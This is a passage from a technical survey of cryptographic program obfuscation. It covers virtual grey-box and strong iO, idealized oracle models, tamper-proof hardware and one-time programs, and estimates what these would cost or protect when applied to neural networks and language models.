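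### VGB for general circuits

Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues study the obfuscation of general circuits using a stronger version of iO. Ordinary iO hides which of two circuits was obfuscated only if they agree on every input. Strong iO also hides which of two distributions a circuit was drawn from, if both are concentrated around the same function. A distribution is concentrated around a function if, on any fixed input, a circuit drawn from it differs from that function with only negligible probability.

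A checker for a random 128-bit password and a program that rejects every input compute different functions, so iO guarantees nothing about their obfuscations. But the checker accepts any fixed input with probability only $2^{-128}$, so strong iO requires the two obfuscations to be indistinguishable. If they are, the obfuscated checker can't reveal its random password, because the rejecting program doesn't contain one.

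Bitansky and colleagues prove that strong iO and VGB security are the same thing, without any unproved assumption. The easy direction is that VGB implies strong iO, since polynomially many queries can't separate two such random choices. For the converse, they build a simulator that starts with every circuit in the class $\mathcal{C}$ as a candidate and narrows the list:

1. It queries the input that splits the candidates most evenly and discards those that give the wrong answer. It repeats this as long as some query is sure to remove at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them, which takes at most about $\log|\mathcal{C}|/\varepsilon$ queries. Afterwards, on every input, at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the candidates agree.
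2. The attacker may still recognize a few particular candidates, because their details could be written into its code. Strong iO implies that these can't all stay close to the majority, so a small set of further queries separates them from it. Either the answers eliminate more candidates, or the real circuit isn't one that the attacker recognizes.
3. Once the attacker can't tell the real circuit from a random remaining candidate, the simulator obfuscates such a candidate and runs the attacker on it.

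The simulator makes only polynomially many queries, but choosing them may take more than polynomial time, so strong iO gives VGB rather than VBB security in general. For some classes of programs, including password checkers, an efficient simulator can choose the queries, so strong iO gives VBB security.

A guarantee only slightly stronger than strong iO is impossible in general. *Structure-preserving compilers from new notions of obfuscations* (Campanelli, Francati and Orlandi, 2022) proposes oracle-indistinguishability obfuscation, which aims to hide the difference between programs that efficient queries can't tell apart. It may hold for particular cryptographic programs, but the 2001 family shows that it can't hold for every circuit. Efficient queries can't distinguish $C$ joined with $D$ from $Z$ joined with $D$, but anyone who has code for them can, however that code is written. This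 doesn't rule out strong iO, because someone with unlimited computing time can tell the two apart through queries.

Bitansky and colleagues obtain strong iO, and therefore VGB, for the class NC1, which contains circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input length. Neural networks with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision are shallow enough to be in NC1. The construction uses graded encodings, which hide numbers but let anyone add them, multiply them a limited number of times and test whether a final result is zero. The security assumption is, roughly, that if no one can distinguish two collections of hidden numbers using these operations, then no one can distinguish them from their encodings in any other way.

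The 2001 counterexample refutes the simplest form of that assumption. Suppose the hidden numbers describe an ideal obfuscation of an unobfuscatable program. The permitted operations then reveal no more than queries do, but the encodings amount to code for the program, and an attacker can extract the secret from that code. Pass, Seth and Telang repaired the assumption by applying it only to collections that a party with unlimited time couldn't distinguish using polynomially many permitted operations. Bitansky and colleagues need a somewhat stronger version. They also show that VGB for all circuits would yield a restricted form of these encodings, so something like the assumption seems unavoidable.

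The evidence for the assumption has weakened since 2014, because cryptanalysts have found attacks on both main candidate encodings, including attacks on obfuscators built from them. The 2020 constructions of iO avoid graded encodings, but they have been proven to achieve only iO. The evidence that VGB obfuscation is possible for shallow circuits is therefore much weaker than the evidence for iO.

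The assumption also limits how quickly an algorithm can decide whether a circuit $C$ with $n$ inputs ever outputs 1. It implies that no algorithm can do this in $2^{o(n)}$ steps, even with an extra factor polynomial in the size of $C$. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 don't by themselves refute this, because the standard translation of a circuit into 3-SAT adds a variable for every gate. Their running time would therefore depend on the number of gates, which can be far larger than the number of inputs.

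*Simulation-Secure Functional Encryption in the Bounded Storage Model* (2023) gives grey-box obfuscation for all polynomial-size circuits without any computational assumption, as long as the attacker has limited quantum memory. The program arrives as a stream of quantum states, and the user can't store it for later.

### What VGB would leave exposed in a network

No published theorem establishes how much VGB obfuscation would protect a neural network, but a counting argument gives a good idea. Assume that the simulator knows the network's architecture and that the network gives one fixed answer to each input. If the network's parameters take up $B$ bits, there are only $2^B$ ways to set them, so networks with this architecture compute at most $2^B$ different functions.

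The simulator queries the network on $m$ random inputs, drawn for instance from ordinary prompts, and then searches all $2^B$ settings for one that reproduces every answer. A setting that errs on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs matches all $m$ answers with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that any such setting survives is therefore at most

$$2^B e^{-\varepsilon m},$$

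which falls below 1 once $m$ exceeds $(B \ln 2)/\varepsilon$.

For 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, $B$ is $1.28 \times 10^{11}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the simulator needs about $9 \times 10^{12}$ queries, and another 1,400 reduce the chance of failure to one in a million. The definition permits this many queries because the number grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. It also permits the search, which would take up to $2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ trials.

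A VGB obfuscator could therefore reveal a complete set of readable weights for a network that agrees with the original on 99% of inputs, which would do little to help an owner who wants to hide how the model works. VGB would still protect behaviour that random queries almost never reach, such as a special response to a long random trigger phrase, because the simulator can't find that phrase any more easily than it can find a password.

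### Functions drawn at random

VBB security has to hold for every function in a class. In many applications, though, a computer generates the key at random, and Hofheinz, Malone-Lee and Stam (2010), in *Obfuscation for Cryptographic Purposes*, ask for security only on average over that choice. At the same time they ask more of the simulator, which must produce a whole fake obfuscation instead of one bit. For every efficient distinguisher $D$ there must be an efficient simulator $S$ such that, for a function $f$ drawn at random from the class,

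$$\bigl|\Pr[D^{f}(O(f)) = 1] - \Pr[D^{f}(S^{f}) = 1]\bigr| \le \alpha(n).$$

The distinguisher can query $f$ while it examines the program.

Password checkers become very easy to obfuscate. The obfuscator publishes $\Pi(x)$ in place of the password $x$, where $\Pi$ is a one-way permutation. Anyone can then check a guess by applying $\Pi$ to it and comparing the result with $\Pi(x)$. The simulator publishes $\Pi(x')$ for another random string $x'$. A distinguisher could detect the substitution only by querying $f$ on $x$ or $x'$. It has practically no chance of doing so, because it would have to invert $\Pi$ to find the string whose image was published, or guess the other string with no information about it.

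This protection is limited because a one-way permutation may reveal half the bits of its input and still be hard to invert, so the published value could expose half of the password. VBB security forbids revealing even the first bit, so an obfuscator can meet the average-case definition and still fail the VBB one. The proof also fails for passwords that people choose. For example, if the permutation reveals the first half of the password and the second half is always the same, the attacker learns the whole password.

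Drawing the function at random doesn't avoid the 2001 theorem, because the secrets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were already random. Hofheinz and colleagues confirm that the argument applies to their definitions. Because the simulator must produce a complete fake program, the definition also excludes every pseudorandom function, as does the strictest of the four 2001 versions. More generally, a deterministic function satisfies the average-case definition only if an efficient algorithm can approximately learn it from queries, so obfuscation could conceal little about it.

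The more demanding requirement makes the definition useful inside larger systems. *Securely Obfuscating Re-Encryption* (Hohenberger, Rothblum and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of the forgery problem that the one-bit definition leaves open. An obfuscator could attach a valid signature on a random document to each signing program and plausibly still satisfy that definition, because a simulator can request such a signature itself. Under the paper's average-case definition, a scheme that is secure against attackers with query access stays secure when they get the obfuscated program, provided one can carry out the security test using only queries to the same program.

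Hofheinz and colleagues use this to recover part of Diffie and Hellman's plan. Obfuscating the encryption program of a secure private-key cipher under their definition produces a public-key cipher that is secure against eavesdroppers. A stricter version also protects against attackers who can get other messages decrypted. Their example is a public-key cipher used as a private-key one, so it proves that the definitions can be met but produces no new cipher.

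Wichs and Zirdelis prove a stronger positive result for a restricted class of programs, those that apply a function to the input and accept if the result equals a secret target. Their obfuscation hides both the function and the target, as long as the target is hard to guess even for someone who knows the function. The proof relies on the standard assumption that certain noisy linear equations are hard to solve.

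### Forwarding encrypted mail

The restriction to learnable functions doesn't apply when the function is randomized. A distinguisher can't test a randomized program by comparing its answer with the function's answer, because two correct answers to the same question may look unrelated. Hohenberger and colleagues use this to obfuscate a program that turns mail encrypted for Alice into mail encrypted for Bob. A mail server could run such a program without being able to read the messages.

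In their scheme Alice's secret key contains two numbers, $a_1$ and $b_1$, and Bob's contains $a_2$ and $b_2$. An encryption of $m$ for Alice has three parts,

$$\bigl(g^{a_1 r},\; g^{b_1 s},\; g^{r+s} \cdot m\bigr),$$

where $g$ is a public group element and $r$ and $s$ are fresh random numbers. Alice removes $a_1$ and $b_1$ from the exponents of the first two parts, multiplies the results and divides the third part by the product.

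An obvious way to convert the message is to give the server the ratios $a_2/a_1$ and $b_2/b_1$. The server raises the first part to the power $a_2/a_1$, which turns $g^{a_1 r}$ into $g^{a_2 r}$, and converts the second part the same way. Bob can then decrypt the result. The ratios don't directly reveal anyone's key, but the server can invert them to convert Bob's mail into mail for Alice, which it couldn't do with only query access to the original program.

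Hohenberger and colleagues instead pick a random group element $y$ and publish $y^{a_2/a_1}$, $y^{b_2/b_1}$ and $y$. The server applies the ratios through a bilinear map, an operation that takes two group elements and multiplies their exponents. The output is in a different group, so nobody can reverse the conversion or apply it twice. The program also adds fresh randomness to each message before and after converting it.

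The simulator outputs three random group elements as a fake program. The program's results are useless, but nobody can tell without Bob's key. The proof relies on two assumptions about groups with bilinear maps and covers only randomly generated keys.

Obfuscating a language model in the same way is unlikely to work, even if the model samples its answers at random and so is also a randomized function. The fake mail program escapes detection because its output is encrypted, but a distinguisher can read a language model's answers. A simulator would therefore have to learn the model from queries well enough to write a program whose answers are as good as the model's.

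### No worse than any equivalent program

Goldwasser and Rothblum's definition compares the obfuscated program with other programs instead of with query access. The output of a best-possible obfuscator must leak no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function. Formally, for every efficient learner $L$ there must be an efficient simulator $S$ such that, whenever $C_1$ and $C_2$ have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can tell $L(O(C_1))$ from $S(C_2)$.

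For efficient obfuscators, best-possible obfuscation is equivalent to iO. If $O$ satisfies iO, the simulator $S$ can run the learner on $O(C_2)$, which is indistinguishable from $O(C_1)$. Conversely, if $O$ is best-possible, consider a learner that returns its input unchanged. Then $O(C_1)$ and $O(C_2)$ are both indistinguishable from $S(C_2)$, and therefore from each other.

The new formulation makes it easier to see what iO can protect. Suppose a password checker contains its password $x$ in plain form and is padded with idle gates until it is as large as the version that stores only $\Pi(x)$. The two programs compute the same function, so their obfuscations are hard to tell apart. Anyone who could recover $x$ from the first obfuscation could also recover it from the second. Since they could make the second themselves from $\Pi(x)$, they could invert $\Pi$. But $\Pi$ is hard to invert,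 so the obfuscated checker hides the full password, even if its owner doesn't know about $\Pi$. In general, an equivalent program that hides the secret must exist, but the owner doesn't have to find it.

Best-possible obfuscation doesn't protect a secret if every program that computes the same function reveals it. This is true of every function in the 2001 family, so a best-possible obfuscation of one may reveal its secret too. Goldwasser and Rothblum give a simpler example using ordered decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that read each input bit at most once and in a fixed order. Anyone can efficiently reduce such a diagram to a unique smallest form. If an obfuscator must also output a diagram, that smallest form is the best possible obfuscation. If the diagram is a password checker, anyone can read the password from its smallest form.

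A neural network's owner faces the same uncertainty. Reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so iO would hide which order the owner used. The owner couldn't conclude that iO also hides something valuable, such as how the model carries out a task, without reason to believe that some equivalent circuit of similar size hides it.

Goldwasser and Rothblum also show that the guarantee can almost certainly hold only against observers with limited computing power. If obfuscations had to look alike even to an observer with unlimited time, the existence of a best-possible obfuscator for simple logic formulas would imply that the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Most researchers believe that this hierarchy of complexity classes is infinite.

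iO is still far too slow to use. *Obfuscation* puts the running time of the best-founded schemes above $\lambda^{10}$. The security parameter $\lambda$ is usually at least 100, so these schemes would need more than $10^{20}$ steps. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) notes that they are also insecure against quantum computers. A faster design, Diamond iO, relies on less tested assumptions and was still infeasible in July 2026, according to *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026). *Machina iO*, PSE's project to make iO practical, had a roadmap target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits by the third quarter of 2026, but a 1,000-token prompt for a language model takes up roughly 17,000 bits.

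## Why does the impossibility disappear in some idealized models?

Cryptographers can keep the full VBB definition and change the setting. In an idealized model, everyone can use a perfect component, called an oracle, that nobody can look inside. Both the obfuscated program, while it runs, and the attacker can call the oracle. The 2001 attack has to feed the obfuscated program to itself gate by gate, and it can't do this for the work done inside the oracle because that work isn't available as gates.

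### An oracle that stores circuits

Barak and colleagues gave the first example in the same paper as the impossibility proof. Their oracle has two functions. The first takes a $k$-bit description of a circuit $C$ and $k$ random bits, and returns a random $6k$-bit label. Two requests get the same label only if they are identical. The second function takes a label and an input $y$ and returns $C(y)$, or an error symbol if the label is not in use. To obfuscate a circuit, its owner gets a label for it and publishes a tiny program that sends the label and the user's input to the oracle.

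If the description of $C$ is 1,000 bits long, its label is 6,000 bits long. A simulator can pick a random 6,000-bit string and run the attacker on it. Whenever the attacker asks the oracle to run that string, the simulator queries $C$ and passes on the answer. The attacker could detect the simulation by guessing a label that it never requested. But only $2^{2000}$ of the $2^{6000}$ possible strings are labels, so each guess succeeds with probability $2^{-4000}$. This oracle therefore makes VBB obfuscation possible for every circuit.

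The 2001 attack fails here because one half of the obfuscated program, $D$, is too small to make the oracle call that the attack requires. The attacker needs $D$ to evaluate every gate of the other half, $C$, which now consists mostly of one enormous gate, the call to the oracle. To evaluate that gate, $D$ would have to decrypt the input, make the same call and encrypt the answer. The call contains a 6,000-bit label and a 1,000-bit input, but a circuit with a 1,000-bit description can't make a 7,000-bit call, because its description has to account for every bit it sends. Enlarging $D$ doesn't help, because $D$ is part of the original program and the label grows with it. Evaluating one gate at a time avoids this size problem for ordinary circuits, but nobody can split an oracle call into smaller gates.

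The simpler impossibility results hold with any oracle. When $C$ and $D$ are separate circuits, $D$ can be large enough to make the oracle call, and a Turing machine has no fixed size that limits its calls.

The impossibility result for circuits also holds if the oracle accepts only inputs of some fixed length, and the original programs may be larger than that length and may call the oracle. $D$ then also decrypts the input to an oracle call, makes the call and encrypts the answer. The later models in this section avoid this by letting only the obfuscated program call the oracle.

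*Protecting Obfuscation against Algebraic Attacks* (Barak, Garg and colleagues, 2014) treats it as trivial that some oracle makes obfuscation possible, since an oracle can store the programs and run them. The more useful questions are how simple the oracle can be and whether real code could imitate it.

### Random oracles

A random oracle is a public function whose outputs are all random. Cryptographers often prove a scheme secure with a random oracle and then replace the oracle with a hash function such as SHA-3. If a random oracle were enough for general obfuscation, the same replacement would give a practical obfuscator to try.

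Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004), in *Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation*, used a random oracle to obfuscate access-control programs, which reveal secrets to users who enter the right passwords. In a simple case, the program is a digital locker with message $m$ and password $x$. The obfuscator picks a random string $r$ and publishes three values, where $R$ is the oracle:

$$r, \qquad R(r, x, 0), \qquad m \oplus R(r, x, 1).$$

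A user checks a guess against the second value and, if it matches, uses the guess to unmask the third.

The simulator publishes three random strings and answers the attacker's oracle calls, so it sees every guess the attacker tries. It submits each guess to the original program. If the program returns $m$, the simulator chooses the oracle's answers so that the published strings match the guess and unmask to $m$. When the attacker computes a real hash function privately, the simulator can't see the guesses or choose the outputs.

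Lynn and colleagues saw their work as a first step towards obfuscating regular expressions (patterns for searching text), which the 2001 theorem doesn't rule out. They also asked whether a random oracle would be enough to obfuscate every circuit.

Canetti and colleagues proved that it isn't, assuming that trapdoor permutations exist. They show how to turn any obfuscator that uses a random oracle into one that doesn't, at the price of some errors:

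1. Run the original obfuscator and make up a random answer to each of its oracle calls.
2. Run the resulting program on many random inputs. If it makes a call that the obfuscator also made, give the same answer, and otherwise make up a new one. Record all the calls and answers from these test runs.
3. Publish the program with this record and a supply of random answers for any other calls.

Publishing the obfuscator's own calls would make the new program exactly correct, but it might not be safe. For example, the obfuscator may have called the oracle on the key it was hiding. The record of the test runs is safe because anyone with the original obfuscated program and the oracle could have made it.

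The new program can go wrong only if an input leads to a call that the obfuscator made but that never came up in the tests. Suppose a particular call comes up at a given point in a run with probability $p$. The chance that $t$ tests miss it and the next run then makes it is $p(1-p)^t$, which is less than $1/t$ for every $p$. Common calls almost certainly appear in the tests, and rare ones seldom matter. If the obfuscator made 10,000 calls and the program makes at most 1,000 per run, a billion tests keep the extra error below

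$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 1{,}000}{10^9} = 1\%.$$

The result would be an obfuscator for ordinary code whose obfuscated programs give the correct output on at least 99% of inputs. Bitansky and Paneth's robust unobfuscatable functions rule this out, so the original obfuscator can't exist either.

This method works because a random oracle's answers are independent of each other, so the new program can safely make up any answer that isn't in its record. It can't do that with the oracle that stores circuits, whose answers all depend on the stored circuit.

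### Computing with hidden numbers

Graded encodings lie between these two extremes. In the ideal version, the oracle keeps a table of numbers modulo a large prime $p$. Users see only an encoding of each number, which is a string that reveals nothing about it. Each number also has a level, which is a set such as $\{1,2\}$. Users can ask the oracle to add two numbers at the same level, or to multiply two numbers whose levels share no elements. The level of the product is the union of the two levels. Once a number's level is the full set, users can ask whether it is zero. This zero test is the only operation that reveals anything about the hidden numbers.

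*Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation for All Circuits via Generic Graded Encoding* (Brakerski and Rothblum, 2014) achieves VBB obfuscation for all circuits with such an oracle. Barak, Garg and colleagues then found a similar construction with a proof that needs fewer assumptions. Their construction first rewrites the circuit as a branching program, a sequence of steps that each contain several matrices. In the simplest kind, each step uses one input bit to choose between two matrices, each of which shuffles a few positions. The program outputs 1 if the product of the chosen matrices is the identity, meaning that the shuffles cancel out. David Barrington proved that a circuit of depth $d$ can be converted into a program of at most $4^d$ steps with 5-by-5 matrices. At depth 10 the limit is about a million steps, so the method is efficient only for shallow circuits, those in NC1.

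The obfuscator hides the matrices by replacing each matrix $B$ in step $i$ with $R_{i-1} B R_i^{-1}$, where the $R_i$ are random matrices. When a user multiplies the matrices for all the steps, each $R_i^{-1}$ cancels with the $R_i$ in the next step. Joe Kilian had shown earlier that the randomized matrices for any single input reveal nothing except their product.

But the obfuscated program has to work on every input, so it must contain the matrices for both values of each bit. An attacker could treat a bit as 0 in one step and as 1 in another, which may reveal information that no real input would. The levels prevent this. Suppose the program reads its only input bit twice, and the full set is $\{1,2,3\}$:

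| | Level in step 1 | Level in step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix for bit 0 | $\{1,2\}$ | $\{3\}$ |
| Matrix for bit 1 | $\{1\}$ | $\{2,3\}$ |

Using the same bit twice gives the full set. If the attacker uses 0 and then 1, both levels contain 2, so the oracle returns no product. If the attacker uses 1 and then 0, the product is at level $\{1,3\}$ and the attacker cannot test it.

An attacker might also try to learn something about a huge number of inputs with one test, for instance by leaving some input bits unset. To prevent this, Barak, Garg and colleagues make every step read two input bits, with every pair of bits read in at least one step. The levels then tie the value of each bit to the values of all the others.

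To run the program, a user combines the handles into an encoding of

$$s^{\mathsf T}\Bigl(\prod_i B_i - I\Bigr)\,t \;\cdot\; \prod_i \alpha_i,$$

and tests whether it is zero. Here the $B_i$ are the original matrices that the input selects, $I$ is the identity, and $s$ and $t$ are random secret vectors. Each $\alpha_i$ is a random nonzero number that the obfuscator attached to the selected matrix. If the program's output is 1, the bracket is zero and so is the whole expression. If the output is 0, the expression is nonzero except with negligible probability.

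The simulator gives the attacker random handles and treats the numbers behind them as unknowns. Additions and multiplications only build longer algebraic expressions, so the simulator needs information about $C$ only for the zero tests. It splits each tested expression into at most polynomially many parts, each belonging to one input. Querying $C(x)$ is enough to tell whether a part belonging to input $x$ is zero. Parts for different inputs contain different products of the random $\alpha$ values, so they almost never cancel, and the whole expression is zero only if every part is.

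This proof covers attackers who can output anything, so it meets the most demanding of the four versions of VBB security. Outputting the obfuscated program no longer helps the attacker, because the program is a list of handles that can only be run by calling the oracle, which the test of the attacker's output can't do.

To prove VBB security, Brakerski and Rothblum had to assume the Bounded Speedup Hypothesis, which is roughly that no efficient algorithm can check a 3-SAT formula against more than polynomially many candidate solutions at once. They used it to rule out attackers who test too many inputs with one expression. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis and therefore this stronger hypothesis too, so Brakerski and Rothblum's VBB proof no longer holds. Their proof that the same approach gives indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) in this model doesn't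 need the hypothesis, and neither does the VBB proof of Barak, Garg and colleagues, so both still hold.

### From shallow circuits to all circuits

Brakerski and Rothblum use fully homomorphic encryption to extend obfuscation from NC1 to all circuits. Applebaum's *Bootstrapping Obfuscators via Fast Pseudorandom Functions* (2014) needs only a pseudorandom function that a shallow circuit can compute, and a similarly simple one-way function.

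Applebaum's method uses a randomized encoding, which replaces $f(x)$ with a longer, partly random string. Anyone can compute $f(x)$ from the string but learn nothing else about $f$. A shallow circuit can produce this string even when $f$ needs a deep one, so the owner obfuscates the shallow circuit and publishes the result with the decoding procedure.

A user who chose the encoding's random bits could recover $f$, and so could a user who saw many inputs encoded with the same bits. Applebaum's circuit therefore computes the bits by applying the pseudorandom function to the input, with the key hidden inside the obfuscated circuit. Each input then gets its own random-looking bits, and repeating an input reveals nothing new.

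If factoring is hard, some pseudorandom functions are in TC0. This is the class of functions that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can compute with threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. An idealized model that allows VBB obfuscation of TC0 therefore allows it for every circuit. Barak and colleagues showed that, under the same assumption, TC0 contains a version of their unobfuscatable family. Applebaum suggests that if an idealized model makes it possible to obfuscate even one class that ordinary code can't protect, it may make it possible to obfuscate everything.

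### How much structure is enough?

The construction with graded encodings multiplies together at least one hidden number for each step of the branching program. The degree is the maximum number of factors the oracle allows in one product, so a million-step program needs a degree of at least a million. Pass and shelat (2015), in *Impossibility of VBB Obfuscation with Ideal Constant-Degree Graded Encodings*, proved that no constant degree is enough for general VBB obfuscation if trapdoor permutations exist.

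Their proof follows Canetti and colleagues in testing the program on random inputs and publishing a record. The record has to be different, though, because the answers to zero tests depend on one another. At degree 1, for example, each test checks whether some weighted sum of $k$ hidden numbers is zero. The record lists the sums found to be zero. The new program answers "zero" for any sum that must be zero if the recorded ones are, and "not zero" for any other.

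The first answer is always right. The second is wrong only if the sum is zero and the record doesn't imply that it is. Whenever such a sum appears in a test, adding it to the record increases the number of independent equations, which can never exceed $k$. So at most $k$ test runs can produce such a sum, and after $m$ tests the next run produces one with probability at most $k/(m+1)$. With 1,000 hidden numbers and 100,000 tests, the extra error is below 1%.

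At higher degrees, each possible product of hidden numbers counts as a separate unknown. With 1,000 numbers and degree 2, there are about half a million unknowns, which is manageable. At degree 100 there are more than $10^{144}$, too many to determine with any feasible number of tests. The argument therefore fails when the degree grows with the size of the program, which is the case where obfuscators exist.

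Mahmoody, Mohammed and Nematihaji extend this result in *On the Impossibility of Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation in Idealized Models* to constant-degree encodings over any finite ring, including those where the order of multiplication matters. They also rule out general VBB obfuscation from an ideal version of any finite abelian group, the kind of structure Diffie–Hellman encryption uses. Counting independent equations doesn't work in every one of these settings, so they count all the equations that follow from the record. Each surprise at least doubles that number, so there can't be many surprises.

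Mahmoody and colleagues' third result is that random trapdoor permutations are no better than a random oracle for general VBB obfuscation, even though they are enough for public-key encryption, which researchers don't expect to get from a random oracle alone. All three results again assume that trapdoor permutations exist in the real world.

### A hash function with readable code

Jain, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Pseudorandom Oracle Model and Ideal Obfuscation*, found that a small change to the random oracle makes obfuscation possible. Their oracle uses a pseudorandom function $F$. A user who submits a key $k$ gets back a handle $h$, and anyone who submits $h$ and an input $x$ gets back $F(k,x)$. Whoever chose the key knows the function's complete code, while someone who has just the handle can only query it.

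The construction combines this oracle with functional encryption, in which the key for a function $f$ lets its holder compute $f(z)$ from an encryption of $z$ but reveals nothing else about $z$. The required kind of functional encryption is possible under well-studied assumptions.

In simplified form, the obfuscated program consists of one functional key, the handle $h$ and a single ciphertext. The ciphertext contains the circuit $C$, the key $k$ and an empty prefix. Decrypting it gives two new ciphertexts, one with the prefix 0 and one with the prefix 1, but the result is masked with $F(k, \text{prefix})$. The user gets the mask from the oracle, removes it and continues with the ciphertext that matches the first input bit. The user repeats this for each bit until the prefix is the complete input $x$, at which point decrypting and unmasking gives $C(x)$. For the input 101, the user calls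 the oracle four times, on the empty prefix, 1, 10 and 101.

An attacker must call the oracle at every step of this path, so its calls reveal to the simulator which inputs it is exploring. When the attacker reaches a complete input $x$, the simulator queries $C$ and chooses the oracle's answer so that the unmasked result is $C(x)$. Lynn and colleagues' simulator handled password guesses in much the same way.

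This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for random oracles. The functional key has to compute the mask during decryption, so the obfuscator needs code for the masking function, which a random oracle doesn't have.

For practical use, Jain, Lin and colleagues propose computing $F(k,x)$ as the SHA-3 hash of $k$ followed by $x$, and publishing $k$ itself as the handle, so everyone knows the key. They argue that knowing $k$ shouldn't help, because the only meaningful thing anyone can do with the beginning of a good hash function's input is add the rest and compute the hash. On this view, assuming ideal obfuscation is no more far-fetched than assuming ideal hash functions, which cryptographers do routinely.

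The paper mentions machine learning models as a natural use, since obfuscating a model should hide any training data that users can't already extract from its predictions. The theorem proves this for a program that calls the ideal oracle. If SHA-3 replaces the oracle, the claim becomes a conjecture, and a bolder one than the usual assumption about hash functions, because here the hash function's code runs inside encrypted data.

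### Replacing the oracle with real code

When real graded encodings replace the ideal ones, the obfuscated program is ordinary code again, and the 2001 attack works on it. Brakerski and Rothblum point out that every real encoding scheme must therefore fail to protect the unobfuscatable family. The same reasoning applies when SHA-3 replaces the pseudorandom oracle, so neither ideal component has a perfect replacement in code.

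Random oracles have a similar problem. Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi had shown earlier that some protocols are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. A different protocol might still achieve the same goal in those cases, whereas no obfuscator can protect the 2001 family.

The proofs are still useful because they rule out every attack that ignores how the encodings are built. Such an attack, whether it mixed inputs or used a cleverer algebraic trick, would break the obfuscator with every encoding scheme. An attacker must instead find a weakness in a particular scheme. Cryptanalysts broke the early candidates this way, so the proofs guarantee little once real encodings replace the ideal ones.

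Barak, Garg and colleagues regard their theorem as heuristic evidence that the method protects natural functions, which lack the self-reference of the 2001 family. They stress that the theorem can't be used to identify which functions real code can protect. The owner of a neural network therefore can't rely on it. The theorem covers the network, like any other circuit, only when the encodings are ideal. If the encodings are real, the owner would need a separate reason to believe that the network is unlike the 2001 family and that the encodings don't leak in some other way.

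Brakerski and Rothblum suggest looking for obfuscators that work only for functions that can't run code they receive as input. They also note that a manufacturer could keep the oracle by building the graded encodings into sealed hardware, and the same simple device could then protect any program.

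## Can tamper-proof hardware or quantum states get around the proof?

In the 2001 attack, the attacker feeds the obfuscated program its own code, gate by gate. A tamper-proof chip would block this step, as the oracle does in the idealized models, because the attacker would not have the code that runs on the chip. Full VBB security is then possible for as long as nobody can extract the chip's secrets.

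A version of the 2001 attack also works on programs obfuscated as quantum states, even though nobody can copy an unknown quantum state or read it completely.

### A program that runs once

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008), in *One-Time Programs*, looked for the simplest device that would help. A one-time program runs on a single input of the user's choice and then stops working. Software alone can't do this, because the user could keep a copy and run it again. The security definition resembles VBB security, except that the simulator may query the original program only once. The simulator's output must be indistinguishable from the attacker's, even to someone who knows the program.

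The device is a one-time memory, which stores two keys, $k_0$ and $k_1$. The user submits a bit $b$, and the device returns $k_b$ and refuses all further requests. The rest of the program is ordinary software called a garbled circuit, a technique due to Andrew Yao. In its basic form, the owner prepares it as follows:

1. Write the program as a circuit. For every wire, choose two random 128-bit keys, one to stand for 0 and the other for 1.
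2. For every gate, make a table with one entry for each of the four combinations of input bits. Each entry contains the correct key for the output wire, encrypted under the two matching input keys. For an AND gate, three entries contain the output wire's 0 key and one contains its 1 key. Shuffle the entries.
3. Publish the tables, along with a list of which keys on the final wires mean 0 and which mean 1.
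4. Put the two keys for each input wire into a one-time memory of its own.

The devices give the user one key for each input wire. With the keys for a gate's two input wires, the user can open exactly one entry in the gate's table, which gives the key for its output wire. The keys are random strings, so the user can't tell whether a wire carries 0 or 1 until the end. The tables show how the gates are connected, but the owner can hide this by garbling a universal circuit, a fixed circuit that can run any program up to a certain size from a description supplied as data.

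A program with a 128-bit input needs 128 devices, which hold 256 keys, or 4 kilobytes in total. The user can run the program on any one of the $2^{128}$ possible inputs, but doing so uses up all the devices. To try a second input that differs in a single bit, the user would need the other key from one device, and could guess it with probability only $2^{-128}$. Copying the tables doesn't help because they are useless without the keys.

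This basic design leaves a gap in the security proof because an attacker can study the tables and use some of the devices before deciding on the rest of the input. The simulator has to supply fake tables at the start, before it knows the input or what output the tables should give. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by putting a random masking bit in each device, which the device releases along with whichever key the user requests. The user XORs all the masks with the circuit's result to get the real output.

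The simulator can now delay its decision. Suppose the fake tables give 1 and the first 127 masks XOR to 0. When the attacker uses the last device, the input is complete, so the simulator makes its one query. If the correct answer is 0, the simulator sets the last mask to 1, because $1 \oplus 0 \oplus 1 = 0$.

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem covers every program with a known limit on its running time and assumes that one-way functions exist. Goyal, Ishai and colleagues removed this assumption in *Founding Cryptography on Tamper-Proof Hardware Tokens* (2010) and showed that devices storing two single bits, instead of two long keys, are enough.

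The devices need only partial protection. Anything a device has read from its memory may leak at once, but memory it has never read must stay secret, so the device leaves the unused key untouched instead of erasing it. The device also needs one bit that records whether it has been used, which the attacker may read but must not be able to reset.

Even such simple devices aren't on the market. This is probably why nobody uses one-time programs, according to a blog post also called *One-Time Programs* (2022). The post describes an attempt to build such programs from security hardware already in phones and cloud services.

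### What one-time programs would cost for a language model

A language model runs its network once for every token (word or piece of a word) that it generates, so each token would need a new set of devices. A 1,000-token prompt is roughly 17,000 bits, so the first token of the answer would need 17,000 devices. The input then grows by 17 bits with each token, so a 1,000-token answer would use about 25 million devices. The owner could instead make one program that computes the whole answer with only 17,000 devices, but its garbled circuit would have to include the computation for all 1,000 tokens.

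The garbled circuit is already the bigger problem, because it grows with the program's running time. Suppose a model has 8 billion 16-bit parameters and uses each in one multiplication per token. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers by the school method takes 256 AND gates just to multiply the individual bits. With a table of four 128-bit entries (64 bytes) per gate, the tables for these gates alone would take up about 130 terabytes per token.

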